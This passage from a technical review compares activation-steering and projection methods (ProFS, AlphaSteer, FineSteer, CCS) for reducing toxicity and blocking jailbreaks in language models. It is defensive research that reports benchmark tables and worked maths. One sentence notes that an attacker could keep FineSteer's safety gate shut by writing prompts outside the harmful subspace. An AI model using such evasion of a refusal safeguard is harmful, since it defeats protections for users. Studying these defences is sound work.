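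The centring step protects ordinary language. The tokens that μ promotes most are commas and words such as "the" and "and". When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step in GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, the toxicity score fell to 9.9%, far lower than with centring, but the model wrote nonsense, so a low toxicity score alone is weak evidence that an edit worked. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9.

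ProFS removes two directions from GPT-2 (k = 2), both of which promote obscenities. The third and fourth directions promote words about news and politics, so a larger k would have deleted unrelated content. For all other models, k is 10. An automatic rule for separating signal from noise, run on 50 pairs, mostly gave values of 2 or 3, and the final value came from cross-validation.

The choice of layers matters even more. GPT-2 medium has 24, and the paper gives these results for different ranges:

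| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

Editing only the early layers made the model much more toxic. The ProFS paper's main text gives layer 11 as the starting layer for GPT-2 and an appendix gives layer 15, but the headline figures match the run on layers 15 to 24. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a related projection in Mistral 7B was just as sensitive to the choice of layers. Perplexity was 231.7 when the edit started at layer 2 and 9.7 when it started at layer 3.

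ProFS stops the MLPs in the edited layers from writing along the removed directions, but attention and the earlier layers can still write along them.

### The effect on toxicity

To measure toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model 1,199 prompts known to draw out toxic text and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. The figures are averages over three random samples of pairs, and lower is better for both measures.

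| Model | Toxicity, unedited (%) | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, using a quarter as much data. The reduction ranged from 3 points in OPT to 21 in GPT-2. ProFS also raised perplexity more than DPO did in four models. Average scores on seven reasoning and reading tasks changed little, but Mistral 7B's scores on three of them fell by two to three points.

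Toxification Reversal, by Leong and colleagues, uses no labelled pairs and brought GPT-2's toxicity down to 27.9%, about one point above ProFS. It finds a toxic direction while the model runs by comparing a positive and a negative prompt, then steers the attention heads away from that direction. This takes a second forward pass, so ProFS is faster, but it doesn't need less data.

### ProFS and DPO at different data sizes

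The best evidence for ProFS's data efficiency comes from GPT-2 medium, where Uppaal and colleagues tested both methods with 5 to 1,000 pairs. The spread is the standard deviation over three runs.

| Pairs | DPO, toxicity (%) | ProFS, toxicity (%) | ProFS, spread | ProFS, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | – | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 4.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
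| 20 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 4.7 | 32.0 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 31.4 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 28.6 | 3.3 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 | 0.9 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 | 0.7 | 32.3 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered toxicity by 17.4 points, which is 81% of its effect with 1,000 pairs. DPO lowered it by 0.6 points with the same 50 pairs, or 6% of its full effect. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Uppaal and colleagues also say that five pairs are enough to reduce toxicity. That is likely but far from certain, since there were only three runs, with a spread of about four points, and ten pairs did slightly worse than five.

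With five pairs, ProFS achieves roughly a third of its full reduction in toxicity but more than half of its full rise in perplexity. It always deletes k directions completely, whether or not there is enough data to identify them reliably.

Some of DPO's weakness here may come from its settings. Its perplexity stayed between 29.7 and 29.8 at every size, so training on small sets barely changed the model. Uppaal and colleagues tuned k and the layers for ProFS, but for DPO they used default settings from earlier work and stopped training when the validation loss levelled off. A DPO run with larger steps might have lowered toxicity further while raising perplexity somewhat, as ProFS does. More data would not have brought DPO level with ProFS, since training on 2,000 pairs only reduced toxicity to 36.4%.

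The curve also cannot carry over unchanged to the larger models, because five pairs give D at most five nonzero singular values, which is enough for k = 2 but not for k = 10.

### Why swapped labels hardly matter

Uppaal and colleagues then swapped the labels in some of the pairs, so that the toxic text was labeled clean and vice versa. Each method used 500 pairs.

| Pairs swapped | DPO, toxicity (%) | ProFS, toxicity (%) |
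|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| 30% | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 51.4 | 28.2 |

The right singular vectors of D₀ are the eigenvectors of D₀ᵀD₀, which is the sum of δᵢδᵢᵀ over the pairs, where δᵢ = tᵢ − cᵢ. Swapping tᵢ and cᵢ turns δᵢ into −δᵢ, but (−δᵢ)(−δᵢ)ᵀ = δᵢδᵢᵀ, so the sum and the singular vectors do not change.

The centring step makes this invariance only approximate. Uppaal and colleagues' proof treats μ as fixed, but μ is the average of the texts labelled clean, so it changes whenever a swap puts a toxic text among them. The invariance still holds well in practice because the toxic and clean averages point in almost the same direction in every layer of GPT-2 medium, so deleting one has nearly the same effect as deleting the other. It would be exact if μ were the average of all the texts, toxic and clean.

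An average-difference vector has no such protection against swapped pairs. If a share p of the pairs is swapped at random, the expected average shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its true length, while the total squared length of the differences stays the same. With 10% swapped, a noise ratio r of 3 rises to 5.25, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 23 pairs instead of 13. With half swapped, the expected average is zero.

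ProFS resists these errors because it makes almost no use of the labels. It depends on which texts are paired, but it would compute nearly the same edit if every label were wrong. A pair in which neither text is toxic can still make the edit worse, because it adds a row of irrelevant differences to D, and some of the supposedly toxic texts in Lee and colleagues' data are harmless.

To make a model less toxic, ProFS relies on toxicity being something extra that clean text lacks. Suppose toxic texts have a coordinate of 4 along v₁ and clean texts have 0. Setting the coordinate to zero then moves toxic activations to where the clean ones are. If the coordinates were 2 and −2 instead, the differences would be the same and ProFS would compute the same edit, but it would move both kinds of text to the middle. The assumption is plausible for swearing, but less so for opposites such as praise and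 criticism, where neither is just the absence of the other and deleting the direction might only blur the distinction.

The same reasoning casts doubt on a broader result. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs of preferred and rejected replies from a general dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the ProFS model's replies to the original model's 78.2% of the time, and the DPO model's replies 74.1% of the time. If the two averages are as nearly parallel in this dataset as in the toxicity data, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in every pair would have produced much the same ProFS model, so its win rate would depend little on which replies people preferred.

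### The argument that ProFS is a denoised DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates the first step of DPO with the noise taken out. They model one layer at a time and assume that the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWh), where h is the activation, W a weight matrix and w_y the output vector for y. For continuations of one token, the gradient of the DPO loss at the start of training is then proportional to

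(1/n) Σ (w⁺ᵢtᵢᵀ − w⁻ᵢcᵢᵀ)

where w⁺ᵢ and w⁻ᵢ are the output vectors of the tokens that continue the toxic and the clean text. They also assume that the activations have a simple structure:

tᵢ = aᵢμ + Bfᵢ + sᵢ + noise

cᵢ = bᵢμ + sᵢ + noise

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are numbers, B holds the toxic directions, fᵢ sets how much of each is present, and sᵢ is context that both texts share. Putting this into the gradient gives a term in B, but also terms in μ, sᵢ and the noise. The context does not cancel because w⁺ᵢ and w⁻ᵢ multiply it differently. DPO has to average these extra terms away over many pairs. ProFS subtracts first, which removes sᵢ exactly, then deletes μ and uses the SVD to separate B from the noise. In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and independent noise of equal size in every coordinate, the bound on the error in that direction shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√d.

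The argument explains well why taking differences within pairs reduces the data needed, but it is weaker as a link between ProFS and DPO. In the gradient, B appears on the input side of W, so a denoised step would change how W responds to certain input directions, as W(I − P) does. ProFS instead uses (I − P)W, which removes directions from W's output. Swapping the labels in every pair also reverses DPO's first step but leaves ProFS almost unchanged. In practice, DPO takes many steps through a nonlinear model.

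Measurements on GPT-2 give some independent support. Uppaal and colleagues computed first-step DPO gradients for the matrices that ProFS edits, projected each gradient onto the subspace that ProFS removes, and divided the projection's length by the gradient's. The ratio was well above that for a random matrix, and it grew with the number of pairs and towards the later layers. But it stayed below one half, so more than three quarters of the gradient's squared length lay outside the subspace. Uppaal and colleagues treat that remainder as noise, though it could also include useful changes that a projection cannot make.

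### Tests on newer models

The original experiments used models from 2019 to 2023. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested ProFS on newer models as a baseline for their own method, GLOSS. They again gave ProFS 500 pairs and DPO 2,000, and used the same toxicity prompts.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited (%) | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
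| Qwen3-4B | 47.1 | 36.8 | 27.7 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 39.2 | 31.7 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9 | 29.2 | 22.7 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 18.8 |

ProFS still reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of five models, but on a second set of prompts DPO reduced it more in two of them, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2. ProFS also raised perplexity by 11 to 24%, compared with at most 10% in the original experiments, and its text was more repetitive than DPO's in all five models. On Qwen3-8B, a method that uses no labelled pairs lowered toxicity more, to 24.3%. It prompts the model to judge its own reply and try again if the reply was harmful, which requires extra generation.

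DPO's reported results differ between papers. After DPO with 2,000 pairs, GPT-J's toxicity is 43.7% in the 2025 paper by Duan and colleagues and 36.7% in their 2026 paper, although the perplexity is the same in both. The lower figure would put DPO slightly ahead of ProFS on that model.

Duan and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs for ProFS, but they did for GLOSS, which begins with nearly the same SVD of paired differences. GLOSS then keeps the directions that promote words from a list of obscenities and combines them into one subspace for all the edited layers. Across six models, 50 pairs gave GLOSS only 12 to 24% of the reduction in toxicity it achieved with 500. For ProFS in GPT-2 medium, the same measure was 82%. Either GPT-2 is unusually easy, perhaps because two directions are enough for it, or GLOSS's extra steps need more data. Testing ProFS with different numbers of pairs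 on one of the newer models would show which explanation is right.

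## AlphaSteer and FineSteer: projections that leave ordinary prompts alone

ProFS applies one projection to every prompt, and one side effect is that the model has higher perplexity on ordinary text. AlphaSteer and FineSteer try to avoid such side effects. Both make a chat model refuse harmful requests more reliably, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals. Both also use examples of ordinary prompts to learn when to do nothing. An ordinary prompt needs no good or bad answer attached, so it takes less work to collect than a contrastive pair, but the prompts have to cover the range of things users ask.

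### The null space of ordinary prompts

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts the activations of n ordinary prompts in the columns of a matrix H with d rows. The null space it needs is the set of directions u for which uᵀH = 0, so every activation in H has a coordinate of zero along u. (Textbooks call this the left null space.) An edit whose size depends only on coordinates along these directions is zero for all n prompts.

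The null space can be found with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of H. The squared coordinates of the n activations along the singular direction uᵢ add up to sᵢ², so the directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. It is easier to decompose HHᵀ, which has the same null space and singular values sᵢ², because it is d × d regardless of the number of prompts. If the columns of Û are the null directions, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ gives PH = 0.

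For example, a model of width three might have activations (2, 1, −2), (2, −2, 1) and (4, −1, −1) on three ordinary prompts. The third is the sum of the other two, so all three lie in a plane. The singular values of H are 5.2, 3 and 0, and the direction with singular value zero is u = (1, 2, 2)/3. A harmful prompt has the activation g = (3, 3, 0). Its coordinate along u is 3, so Pg = 3u = (1, 2, 2).

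Suppose that adding r = (1, 0, −1) makes the model refuse. Set q = (1, 2, 2)/9 and use the edit

h′ = h + (qᵀh)r

For the harmful prompt, qᵀg = 1, so g becomes (4, 3, −1). For the three ordinary prompts, qᵀh = 0, so the edit doesn't change them. A new ordinary prompt at (2, 4, −5) is also unchanged because it lies in the same plane. But one at (2, 1, −1) lies slightly off the plane, so the edit moves it by 2/9 of r. The guarantee covers only the prompts in H and their weighted sums.

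### How AlphaSteer fits its matrix

AlphaSteer's edit is h′ = h + αMPh, where α is the steering strength and M is a d × d matrix. To fit M, Sheng and colleagues need two more sets of activations. One set gives the refusal vector r, which is an average-difference vector between cases where the model refuses and cases where it complies. The other comes from harmful prompts, whose activations form the columns of a matrix G. The regression chooses M to minimise

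‖MPG − R‖² + λ‖MP‖²

where every column of R is a copy of r. The first term asks the edit to produce r for each harmful prompt, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the matrix small. Setting the gradient to zero gives the closed-form solution

M = RGᵀP(PGGᵀP + λP)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it isn't zero.

Because R repeats one vector, the fitted matrix has rank one and can be written as MP = rqᵀ, where q = (PGGᵀP + λP)⁺PG1 and 1 is a column of ones. AlphaSteer therefore makes the same kind of edit as the example. In effect, q is a linear detector fitted by regression to return 1 on harmful prompts and constrained to return 0 on ordinary ones. In the example, λ = 0 gives q = (1, 2, 2)/9, and λ = 1 gives q = (1, 2, 2)/10, so with λ = 1 the harmful prompt receives 90% of r.

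The formula therefore pushes every harmful prompt along the same line, and only the size of the push differs. It also allows qᵀh to be negative, so a prompt with qᵀh = −0.2 moves away from refusal.

### Why the null space is only approximate

The null-space constraint comes from work on changing facts stored in a model's weights. *AlphaEdit* (2024) projected each weight update onto the null space of a matrix representing knowledge that the update should preserve. In theory, that knowledge then stays intact through any number of updates. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that in Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit did disturb that knowledge, increasingly as edits accumulated, and often more than MEMIT, an older method. The cause of this disturbance is also present in steering, but the disturbance does not accumulate there, because each forward pass starts from the same unmodified weights.

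One cause, as *EvoEdit* (2025) points out, is that real singular values are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which they count as zero. *EvoEdit* gives 0.01 as an example and *BetaEdit* gives 0.02. Which directions fall below a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the activations and, unless HHᵀ is divided by n, on the number of prompts. AlphaSteer instead treats a share p of the directions, those with the smallest singular values, as the null space. The other cause, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), is that the null space comes from a finite sample.

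A stricter cut-off does not always reduce the disturbance to ordinary prompts. Let s be the largest singular value of H that the cut-off treats as zero. The root-mean-square value of qᵀh over the prompts in H is at most (s/√n)‖q‖, and q needs a length of at least 1/‖Pg‖ to give a harmful activation g the full push. If s/√n is 0.1 and ‖Pg‖ is 2, the shortest possible q has length 0.5, and the root-mean-square shift of ordinary prompts is at most 5% of r. If a stricter cut-off halves s but also reduces ‖Pg‖ to 0.5, q needs a length of at least 2, and the limit on the disturbance doubles to 10%. The best cut-off depends on how much of the harmful activations lies outside the directions that ordinary prompts use, and measuring this requires held-out prompts of both kinds.

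*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cut-off with a gradual penalty. It chooses the edit with the least expected damage, weighting each change by the second-moment matrix of the activations, which is HHᵀ/n when H holds the sample. Changes are therefore penalized more along directions in which the activations have large components. This restricts the direction of the edit, whereas AlphaSteer restricts which activations trigger it. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a constraint like AlphaSteer's to models that also take images.

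### FineSteer's gate

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, start from the view that ordinary prompts are too varied to model from a limited sample. Harmful prompts have more in common, so FineSteer models those. It subtracts the average harmful activation μ, finds the k directions in which harmful activations vary most, and stores them as the columns of V. The score for a new prompt with activation h is the share of its squared distance from μ that lies in this subspace:

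s(h) = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

If h − μ is (3, 0, 4) and V holds only the first axis, the score is 9/25 = 0.36. The score measures how closely a prompt's difference from the average harmful prompt matches the ways harmful prompts differ from one another. It doesn't depend on the size of that difference, so multiplying h − μ by ten would still give 0.36.

The gate g turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. One version needs no ordinary prompts. It sets a threshold that all but a small share ε of the harmful training prompts exceed. The gate is 1 above the threshold and falls quickly toward 0 below it. With ε = 10% and a sharpness of 2, a prompt that outscores only 5% of the harmful ones gets (0.05/0.10)² = 0.25 of the full push. The threshold comes from the same prompts used to fit V, and these fit V better than new ones will. With few examples, the threshold will therefore tend to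 be too high and the gate will miss attacks.

For the reported experiments, Weng and colleagues by default used ordinary prompts as well, which points to their other version:

g(h) = σ(w × s(h) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting it is a logistic regression on a single score, so the ordinary prompts determine only w and b.

### A vector for each prompt

Once the gate opens, FineSteer computes a vector for the prompt. The training data for this step are harmful prompts, each with a preferred and an undesired response, and each pair of responses yields a difference δ as in contrastive activation addition. FineSteer clusters these differences and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. A small attention module computes a weight for each prototype from the prompt's activation. A second small network then adds a correction within the 10 to 15 directions along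 which the differences vary most. Gradient descent trains both parts to minimize the squared distance between the resulting vector and δ. FineSteer multiplies the vector by g and a steering strength, then adds it to the activation at every token.

This targets an error that more pairs cannot reduce in an average-difference vector, which is the spread of the individual differences around their mean. If the prompt predicts part of that spread, a vector that depends on the prompt can recover that part. Weng and colleagues say that a single direction is enough for refusal, so the benefit should be larger for truthfulness, where answers go wrong in many ways. On TruthfulQA, with 408 questions for training and 409 for testing, FineSteer raised the share of truthful answers in Llama 3 8B from 45.5% to 62.4%, a gain of 16.9 points. AlphaSteer, which Weng and colleagues adapted to the task, reached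 51.8%. The FineSteer abstract describes a 7.6% improvement over Llama 3, but that figure matches FineSteer's lead over TruthFlow, the next-best method.

In Qwen2.5 7B, replacing FineSteer's prompt-specific vector with a fixed one lowered truthfulness from 54.3% to 50.9% and refusals of one type of jailbreak from 97% to 88%. Removing only the gate lowered neither, but it reduced accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics from 95% to 34%.

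### The comparison at 2,000 ordinary prompts

Weng and colleagues tested defence on 700 jailbreak prompts, 100 for each of seven attacks, and GPT-4 judged whether the model refused. They measured side effects on MATH, GSM8K and XSTest. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a Python process, and its figure is the share that the model answers. AlphaSteer normally trains on 12,000 ordinary prompts, but the table also includes versions of both methods that used only 2,000. All figures are percentages.

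| Model and method | Attacks refused | XSTest | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 49.4 | 92.8 | 51 | 87 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.3 | 88.0 | 55 | 91 |
| AlphaSteer, 2,000 prompts | – | 60.0 | 53 | 87 |
| FineSteer | 98.1 | 90.6 | 52 | 89 |
| FineSteer, 2,000 prompts | – | 89.9 | 54 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unedited | 20.6 | 96.4 | 76 | 97 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.4 | 95.7 | 74 | 95 |
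| AlphaSteer, 2,000 prompts | – | 70.4 | 48 | 55 |
| FineSteer | 99.3 | 96.0 | 75 | 95 |
| FineSteer, 2,000 prompts | – | 95.5 | 74 | 94 |

With 2,000 ordinary prompts, FineSteer did about as well on these tests as it did with its full set, and about as well as AlphaSteer did with six times as many. With only 2,000, AlphaSteer wrongly refused far more safe prompts. On Llama, it answered about 70 fewer XSTest prompts than it did with its full set, a drop of 28 percentage points. On Qwen, it also lost 26 points on MATH and 40 on GSM8K. These drops are much too large to be due to chance, unlike the two- or three-point differences elsewhere in the maths columns.

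Weng and colleagues give no refusal scores for either of the smaller versions of FineSteer, which is why the table has dashes there. Those scores matter because a gate that never opened would keep all of the unedited model's scores on ordinary prompts. The claim that FineSteer needs only 2,000 ordinary prompts therefore assumes that it still refused attacks at that size. That seems likely, since most of the method never sees the ordinary prompts. BiPO, which learns one vector and adds it to every prompt, had the opposite problem on Llama, where it refused 99% of attacks but answered only 8.4% of XSTest.

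With full data, FineSteer and AlphaSteer were closer on safety than their Llama averages suggest. One attack, which hides the request in a cipher, accounted for 34 of the 48 points in FineSteer's lead on Llama, summed over the seven attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 98.9% and 98.0%. The two methods ran at nearly the same speed, with FineSteer taking 40.43 milliseconds per token and AlphaSteer 40.38.

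The whole comparison comes from FineSteer. It used AlphaSteer's official code and released refusal vectors, but edited layers 15 and 16 for every method and model, which may not suit each method equally. A cut-off p that works for 12,000 prompts may also be wrong for 2,000.

### Counting what each method has to estimate

Weng and colleagues explain the result by size: AlphaSteer has to optimise high-dimensional matrices and FineSteer's gate is light. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, also say that AlphaSteer's number of parameters, which grows with the square of the width, makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the counts are:

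| Quantity | Numbers to estimate | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer, matrix M as written | 16,777,216 | All three sets of activations |
| AlphaSteer, distinct entries of HHᵀ | 8,390,656 | Ordinary prompts |
| AlphaSteer, detector q | 4,096 | Harmful prompts, within the null space |
| AlphaSteer, refusal vector r | 4,096 | Refusals and compliant replies |
| FineSteer, μ and V | 4,096 × (k + 1) | Harmful prompts |
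| FineSteer, w and b | 2 | Ordinary and harmful prompts |

The explanation is broadly right, but 16.8 million overstates how many numbers the regression has to fit. The fitted matrix has rank one, so once r is known, the regression chooses only the 4,096 numbers in q. The ordinary prompts determine where q may lie, and 2,000 are too few because they span at most 2,000 dimensions, leaving at least 2,096 that look empty. Ordinary prompts outside the sample will have components along many of those dimensions, yet the regression is free to use them to detect harm. With 12,000 prompts, H can span all 4,096 dimensions, and its small singular values then reflect how little ordinary prompts use a direction. Results on XSTest should worsen first, because safe prompts that sound harmful are the most likely to have a large coordinate along q.

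The number of dimensions alone does not explain why only Qwen lost its mathematical ability. Its activations have 3,584 coordinates, fewer than Llama's, so 2,000 prompts leave fewer dimensions unexplored. The cause could be the cut-off or too little mathematics in the sample. For data that describe ordinary behaviour, what the prompts cover may matter as much as how many there are.

FineSteer's flat result is expected, because the method fits two numbers to ordinary prompts and 2,000 prompts are already enough to estimate them precisely. A few hundred might be enough, but the comparison doesn't show where the method would begin to fail. FineSteer has shifted much of the estimation to harmful prompts, which it uses to fit μ, V, the prototypes and the networks that combine them, and the experiment did not reduce the number of those prompts. Harmful prompts are also harder to collect, since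 each needs a preferred and an undesired response, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep the gate shut by writing prompts that stay out of the harmful subspace.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a logistic regression on the activation itself as their gate, with one weight per coordinate. To limit overfitting, they first compress the activations to a few principal components. Fitting AlphaSteer's detector on compressed activations, with the same 2,000 prompts, would show whether the number of dimensions caused its losses.

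## Contrastive covariance steering: removing what the examples share by accident

Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) uses extra examples to correct the steering vector itself, whereas AlphaSteer and FineSteer use them to decide which prompts to steer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues introduced CCS in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) to correct an error that more data of the same kind does not reduce.

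If most of the texts collected to illustrate anger are about traffic, the average difference between these texts and others points partly towards anger and partly towards traffic. Adding this difference to the activations makes the model write about cars. Contrastive pairs that share a prompt cancel out its topic, but the two answers can still differ in style or length. For example, refusals tend to be shorter than helpful replies.

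In the notation used earlier for average-difference vectors, each pair's difference is now μ + c + ε, where μ comes from the behaviour, c from the accidental feature and ε from noise. Averaging removes ε and leaves μ + c. If μ and c are perpendicular, the cosine between the average and μ approaches

‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + ‖c‖²)

which is 0.71 when the two are equally long, however many pairs go into the average. A stability test like Braun's would not detect the problem, because the vector converges to the wrong direction just as quickly as it would to the right one.

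### How CCS builds the vector

CCS needs examples of the target concept and of several other concepts. It takes one activation per text, averaged over the tokens at a single layer, and then works as follows:

1. It averages the activations of each concept c to get μ_c, and averages those averages to get the grand mean m.
2. It measures how far the target concept t lies from the grand mean, δ = μ_t − m.
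3. For every concept it computes a scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over that concept's texts. This equals the concept's covariance matrix plus (μ_c − m)(μ_c − m)ᵀ, so it records both how much the concept's texts vary and how far their average lies from m.
4. It subtracts the other concepts' scatter from the target's: A = S_t − r × (mean of the other S_c). The weight r sets how heavily the other concepts count.
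5. It finds the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, puts them in the columns of a matrix W, and projects the shift onto them: v = WWᵀδ.

For a unit vector u, uᵀS_cu is the mean squared coordinate of concept c's activations along u. The leading eigenvectors of A are therefore directions along which the target's activations lie far from the grand mean and the other concepts' activations mostly do not.

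The projection changes only the vector, once, before the model runs. SEA and ProFS apply their projections to what the model computes, whereas CCS adds a fixed direction:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v/‖v‖

This takes no more computation per token than adding an average-difference vector scaled the same way. The formula scales the vector by ‖h‖, so a strength of 0.6 adds a vector 60% as long as the activation at that token. Most of the strengths chosen for CCS on AxBench were between 0.5 and 0.8, so most of the edits were large.

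For a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate follow the concept and the second the topic. After subtracting the grand mean, the target's texts have the activations (2, 1) and (2, 3), so δ = (2, 2), and half of its squared length comes from the topic. Two other concepts each have texts at (−1, 2) and (−1, −4), with an average of (−1, −1). The scatter matrices, written row by row, are:

- Target: (4, 4) and (4, 5).
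- Each other concept: (1, 1) and (1, 10).
- A with r = 1: (3, 3) and (3, −5).

The largest eigenvalue of A is 4, and its eigenvector is (3, 1)/√10. With k = 1, projecting (2, 2) onto it gives v = (2.4, 0.8), so the topic part is now a third as large as the concept part. With r = 4, A has rows (0, 0) and (0, −35), and its leading eigenvector is (1, 0). The projection is then v = (2, 0), which has no topic part.

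This worked because the other concepts' texts vary widely in topic. If they all had a topic coordinate of −1, their scatter would be (1, 1) and (1, 1), A would be (3, 3) and (3, 4), and v would be about (1.8, 2.2). CCS would then strengthen the topic relative to the concept. It can identify an accidental feature only if that feature also varies among the texts for other concepts.

The choice of other concepts also determines which shared features are treated as accidental and removed. Anger shares a negative tone with disgust and contempt, so if the other concepts are all unpleasant emotions like these, a large r will remove that tone from the vector for anger.

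### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes a topic by deliberately overrepresenting one in the training data. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. They compared CCS with the unprojected shift δ and with an oracle that used the true topic labels to remove the topic direction from δ.

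The unprojected vector scored 0.565 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set, a loss of 46%. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. CCS scored 0.543 on the skewed set, a loss of 12%, and its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction. The oracle scored 0.583. CCS closed most of the gap to the oracle without topic labels, but it used the concept labels of all the other examples.

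These figures also imply a score of about 0.62 for CCS on the natural mix, which is only 9% above the unprojected vector, compared with 77% on the skewed set. This difference is good evidence that the projection removes the confound rather than simply making vectors stronger. The test covers one kind of accidentally shared feature, a topic that corresponds to a single direction in activation space. Differences in style or length may be harder to remove.

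### The comparison on four tasks

Xenos and colleagues then compared CCS with six other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were TruthfulQA with open-ended answers, 50 AxBench concepts, five personality traits and seven emotions. The TruthfulQA score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, as Li and colleagues' score did. For personality and emotion, a language model rated how strongly the text expressed the target from 0 to 100. The reported score is the best result among the steering strengths that kept both fluency and relevance to the task above 85.

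The table gives results for Gemma. PCA refers to the leading components of the target concept's own activations. Linear-AcT fits a map that makes each coordinate's distribution match its distribution on the target texts, and angular steering rotates activations within a plane.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
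| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Average difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Angular steering | 82.1 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| SEA | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| CCS, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

With k and r tuned for each concept, CCS scored higher than every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and task. On AxBench, it beat the next-best steering method by 48 to 70%. Prompting with just one short instruction to focus on the concept did better still on AxBench, scoring 0.97 to 1.05 across the three models, but CCS did better than prompting on the other three tasks.

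Much of CCS's advantage on AxBench comes from how strongly it can express a concept when some loss of quality is acceptable. With no quality requirement, CCS scored 404% above the unedited model on average over the three models, and Linear-AcT, the next best method, scored 198% above it. Requiring at least 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and relevance left 32 of the 50 concepts, and the figures fell to 184% for CCS and 138% for Linear-AcT. At 1.6, only 11 concepts remained, and CCS scored 91% above the unedited model, compared with 87% for PCA.

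Tuning also helped, adding 0.14 to 0.19 points on AxBench. The main result does not depend on it, because CCS with k fixed at 32 and r at 1 still beat all the other steering methods in ten of the 12 combinations. But CCS has two more numbers to tune than the average-difference vector. For each concept, Xenos and colleagues chose k and r by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, then picked the strength that scored best on them. Even with k fixed, trying seven values of r at ten strengths on ten prompts would take 700 graded replies per concept. The chosen values also varied a lot. For references to islands, they were k = 1 and r = 30 on Llama, but k = 32 and r = 0.3 on Qwen.

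### How much of the gain comes from removing confounds

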